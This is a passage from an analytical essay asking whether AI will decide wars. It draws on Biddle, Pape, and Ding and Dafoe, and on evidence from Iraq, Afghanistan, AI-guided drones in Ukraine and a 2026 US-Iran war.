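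The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was the idea's biggest test. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. Commanders could follow their own vehicles on a screen, but the enemy was harder to follow. In early April, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion of about 1,000 soldiers seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad. Between 5,000 and 10,000 Iraqi soldiers then attacked the battalion with dozens of tanks and other armoured vehicles. Marcone later told *MIT Technology Review* that he had been given almost no information about the Iraqi forces nearby. His battalion won anyway, because its tanks and crews were far better.

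After the invasion, insurgents who looked like civilians attacked with roadside bombs. About 140 American soldiers had died when President Bush declared major combat over in May 2003, and roughly 4,500 had died when the last troops left in 2011. Networks eventually helped American special forces share intelligence quickly and increase their raids on insurgents from fewer than 20 a month in 2004 to about 300 a month in 2006. Yet violence kept rising until 2007. It fell after the United States sent more troops and paid Sunni tribes to change sides. The political scientist Stephen Biddle and two colleagues later found that neither step would have been enough alone.

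The invasion's political aim was a stable and friendly Iraq, and no sensor could show which Iraqis would accept the new government.

### Biddle on how armies use their forces

Biddle thinks people learned the wrong lesson from the Gulf War. In a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, he pointed out that roughly 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and that some units stood and fought. He argued that they lost so badly because of a combination of American technology and their own mistakes. Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks, for example, which marked their positions and didn't stop a shell, and they often failed to post guards far enough forward to warn of an attack. Biddle tested this explanation with computer simulations of one tank battle. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided these mistakes, even though the Americans kept all their technology.

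Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* turns this into a general theory. By 1918, armies facing machine guns and artillery had learned to spread out, use cover, move in small groups and fire at defenders to keep their heads down while others advanced. Defenders had learned to arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves. He calls these methods the "modern system". Newer weapons have made it much more dangerous to be in the open but only somewhat more dangerous to be well hidden, so better technology mainly hurts armies that use their forces badly.

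The war in Afghanistan supports Biddle's argument. In 2001, American special forces directed bombs from miles away onto Taliban troops on exposed ridges and destroyed them. By March 2002, the al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley had learned to hide. American forces concentrated their surveillance on an area of about ten by ten kilometres, but Biddle found that it had detected fewer than half of the enemy positions before ground troops ran into them.

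The theory is hard to test because analysts may judge an army's skill partly by whether it won. Biddle's simulations and the Afghan comparison partly avoid this problem because they examine specific behaviour, such as digging in, separately from the result.

### Pape on what bombing can achieve

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared more than 30 air campaigns to learn when bombing makes a government give in. He found that punishing civilians rarely works, because states will bear great suffering for important aims, and that killing or isolating leaders doesn't work either. Bombing sometimes succeeds when it makes the enemy's military plan unworkable, a strategy Pape calls "denial".

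The United States bombed North Vietnam heavily between 1965 and 1968 without success. The war in the South was mostly a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, so the bombers had little to cut off. In 1972 the North attacked with tanks and large units, which needed fuel and ammunition every day. Bombing then worked much better and helped bring Hanoi to a settlement. American aircraft had improved by then, and some carried guided bombs, but Pape thinks the change in the North's strategy mattered more.

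In his 2004 article *The True Worth of Air Power*, Pape accepted that precision weapons had greatly changed war, but mainly by helping ground forces. An enemy that faces only bombers can hide from them. If it also faces an army, it must either mass its troops to stop the army, which gives the bombers a target, or disperse to escape the bombers, which leaves it unable to hold its position.

The best counterexample is Kosovo in 1999, where Serbia withdrew after 78 days of NATO bombing without being invaded. Pape attributes much of Serbia's decision to the growing threat of a ground invasion, but the case still shows that a government sometimes concedes before ground troops arrive.

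### Ding and Dafoe on slow and broad change

Biddle and Pape give reasons to doubt that AI will decide wars at all. It may instead become decisive slowly. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI with electricity and call both "general-purpose technologies", which keep improving, spread into many uses and depend on changes in other technologies to be worth much. Aircraft and submarines don't qualify, however important they are, because their uses are too narrow.

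People in the late nineteenth century expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons such as death rays. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Militaries instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio, and aiming and firing all of a ship's guns together. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness.

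Navies also took a long time to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the Royal Navy adopted wireless telegraphy in 1900, and it was first used in combat in 1904, in the Russo-Japanese War. In 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy network. The US Navy took about 15 years to fully adopt radio, partly because captains disliked a device that let people on land give them orders.

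Ding and Dafoe think electricity's largest effect on war may have been indirect. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% by 1919, which made mass production possible. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

They also expect the benefits to go to countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Russia's army did everything it could to promote electricity, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers. At Tannenberg in 1914, German forces could read detailed Russian orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt them. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. Russia kept up much better in submarines, which suggests that its trouble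 with electricity wasn't due only to general backwardness. Horowitz, by contrast, suggests that commercial AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. By then it should have improved hundreds of dull activities as well as targeting. RUSI reports that the US Defense Logistics Agency already cites more than 200 uses for AI and has 55 models at different stages of deployment.

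Ding and Dafoe admit that one historical case can't establish a timetable, and they note evidence that newer technologies take less time to raise productivity. Factories had to replace their machinery to benefit from electricity, while an army can copy software to every headquarters in a day, and AI can now write much of the extra software it needs. Maven went from sorting drone footage to supporting thousands of strikes in nine years. Retraining officers and building weapons factories will take longer than copying software, but I would still treat the 2050s as a late estimate.

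### What AI guidance does in a drone's last seconds

The war in Ukraine tests all three explanations, because both sides use AI and neither is plainly incompetent. A small attack drone drops low near its target, so hills and buildings block the pilot's radio signal, and it gets closer to any jammer. With "last mile" guidance, the pilot marks the target while the video is still clear. A computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. The drone can fly the last 500 metres without a pilot, which takes 20 seconds at 25 metres a second.

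Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attack that had needed eight or nine drones would need one or two. Her study relied heavily on people who build and use the systems, so the figures are best read as claims about performance in good conditions. RUSI researchers wrote in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

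This kind of guidance helps only the drones that get close enough to lock on. In the hypothetical figures below, half of all drones are lost before that point, for example because the battery fails or the pilot never finds the target.

| | Reach the final approach | Hit from there | Hit overall | Drones needed per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot steers to the end | 50% | 30% | 15% | about 7 |
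| AI steers at the end | 50% | 90% | 45% | about 2 |
| AI steers, but nets and guns stop a third | 50% | 60% | 30% | about 3 |

The overall rate in this example can't exceed 50%, however good the software is. A rate of 75% would require at least three quarters of all drones to reach the final approach, so Bondar's higher figures may cover only drones that had already locked on. Even the smaller gain in the table would be very valuable to an army short of drones and pilots.

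Both armies have found other ways to cope with jamming and drones. From 2024 Russia widely used drones that trail a thin optical fibre for 10 kilometres or more. Nobody can jam the fibre, and it needs no AI, but it can snag and its weight slows the drone. To stop drones of every kind, soldiers hang nets over supply roads, weld cages onto vehicles, fire shotguns and send up interceptor drones. They also camouflage vehicles to make them harder to lock on to, and they move in twos and threes, often in fog.

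### The front in Ukraine in late 2026

The front has moved very little in 2026. Ukraine's army chief put Russia's gains at about 1,700 square kilometres, while Russia claimed 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026, not the 6,500*). Those figures are about 0.3% and 1.1% of Ukraine's territory.

Russia did worse in the autumn. In October it lost more ground than it took for the second month in a row, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank cited in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that the institute counted a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres for November. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) instead counts a net Russian loss in each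 of the six weeks to 30 November. The two counts may differ in how they treat ground that Russian soldiers have only infiltrated, but both show very small changes.

Larger movements are still possible. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) describes a methodical Ukrainian offensive that pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months. Russia meanwhile failed to break through around the town of Dobropillia.

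Biddle's theory explains much of this. Drones have made it extremely dangerous to be in the open, so both armies disperse and hide. But his modern system also lets a skilled attacker gather forces and break through, and constant surveillance has made that much harder. Drones may therefore have changed war more than his theory suggests, though in a way that favours the defender.

AI could still help decide the war by wearing one side down. Ukraine's general staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. Smart and Pfarrer compare this with an economist's estimate that Russia was recruiting about 29,000 soldiers a month. At those rates, Russia would need more than two months to replace one month's losses, which no army can sustain indefinitely. However, the casualty estimate comes from Russia's enemy, and some of the wounded will return to duty. It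 is also unclear how many of the losses AI caused, since pilots still steer many drones all the way to the target, and artillery and mines kill soldiers too.

### Strikes and war aims in Iran

The war in Iran is a better test of what AI targeting can do for a much stronger side. Iran had nothing comparable to Maven, and American and Israeli aircraft flew over the country largely unchallenged. President Trump forecast that the war would last four to five weeks. American forces attacked at roughly the pace this required, hitting more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, but in early December the war was entering its tenth month.

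Price (2026), in *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted*, compares the war's aims with the results as of late August:

| American aim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Eliminate Iran's navy and air force | Officials said both were gone, but small armed boats still harassed ships and laid mines |
| Destroy its arms industry | The secretary of state claimed 80% to 90% attrition |
| Destroy its missiles | Trump claimed 90% in late March and 82% in mid-May, and American forces were still striking launch sites in July |
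| Stop it from getting a nuclear weapon | About 440 kilograms of enriched uranium remained, probably buried under three bombed sites |
| Cut off its support for armed groups abroad | Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, refused to disarm |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz (added during the war) | Largely closed since the war began, though Trump said it was open |

The strikes worked best when the aim was to destroy large objects such as ships and factories. If the missile figures are roughly right, the strikes also did much better than the Scud hunt of 1991. But pilots overcounted launchers in 1991, and Trump's own figure fell by eight points in under two months.

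Better targeting could do much less for the other aims. The Americans think they know where the uranium is, but removing it needs either Iran's permission or a large and dangerous ground operation. The strait carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Iran can close it without a navy, because an occasional drone or mine can be enough to keep commercial ships away. Even a campaign that destroyed nine tenths of Iran's weapons might therefore not reopen it.

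The United States and Israel also tried to win by killing leaders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran Deal May Be Over*, their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran's state survived and kept fighting. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that was supposed to end hostilities and reopen the strait, but it soon collapsed. Stephen N R points out in *The great irony of Trump’s Iran war* that American aims had shrunk from regime change to restoring the strait to its prewar condition.

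By August, American stocks of key weapons had run down, and the administration was relying on economic pressure instead of more strikes. The White House said no negotiations were under way, according to ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026). American strikes resumed in September, but Hindustan Times' *US-Iran war, at 2026-end* (2026) reports that in December Washington was again relying on economic pressure and Tehran was saying the next move was up to the United States.

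This is close to what Pape would have predicted. Killing the leader didn't make Iran give in, and economic pressure, a form of punishment, hadn't done so by December. Denial failed because Iran planned to threaten shipping, which it could do with a few small weapons. It also failed because no invading army forced Iran to gather its troops where aircraft could hit them. AI didn't cause these problems. It made the strikes faster, but slow targeting wasn't what kept the United States from achieving its aims.

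### The reply that it is too early to tell

People who expect AI to decide wars can answer that neither war is a fair test. In Ukraine both sides have similar technology, so their advantages largely cancel out. Iran is a large state with long experience of sanctions, and the United States never tried to occupy it. The AI was also early and narrow. Software that steers a drone for 20 seconds or sorts a target list is far less capable than the superintelligence Aschenbrenner has in mind, so these wars provide very little evidence about his scenario.

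The reply is reasonable for Ukraine. It is less convincing for Iran, where the side with AI was also richer and better armed, and controlled the air. If that side had achieved all its aims, it would have been unclear how much AI contributed. Its failure to do so is more informative, because it shows that good targeting software combined with enormous other advantages isn't always enough to achieve a side's aims.

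Supporters of military AI might prefer to cite the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence and won a lasting victory in 44 days. But humans piloted most of the drones, and Azerbaijani infantry took the town of Shusha, whose fall ended the war. The war fits Pape's view that precision weapons work best alongside an army on the ground.

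Convincing evidence that AI can decide a war would have to come from a war in which the two sides were otherwise fairly equal or the weaker side won. The winner would need to have stated its aims beforehand and achieved them before the loser could copy the technology or find a countermeasure. It would also have to be clear that AI made the difference, for example because units with the software broke through where similar units without it had failed. Finally, the loser would have to accept the result, since it hasn't been beaten if it keeps fighting by other means.

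Better targeting might be enough to defeat an invasion by sea. The attacker has to cross open water in a limited number of large ships, which are hard to hide and take years to replace. If a weaker defender used AI to find and sink most of them in the first week, the invasion would fail, and the defender would have achieved its whole aim by destroying targets. Few war aims are as simple as stopping an attack.
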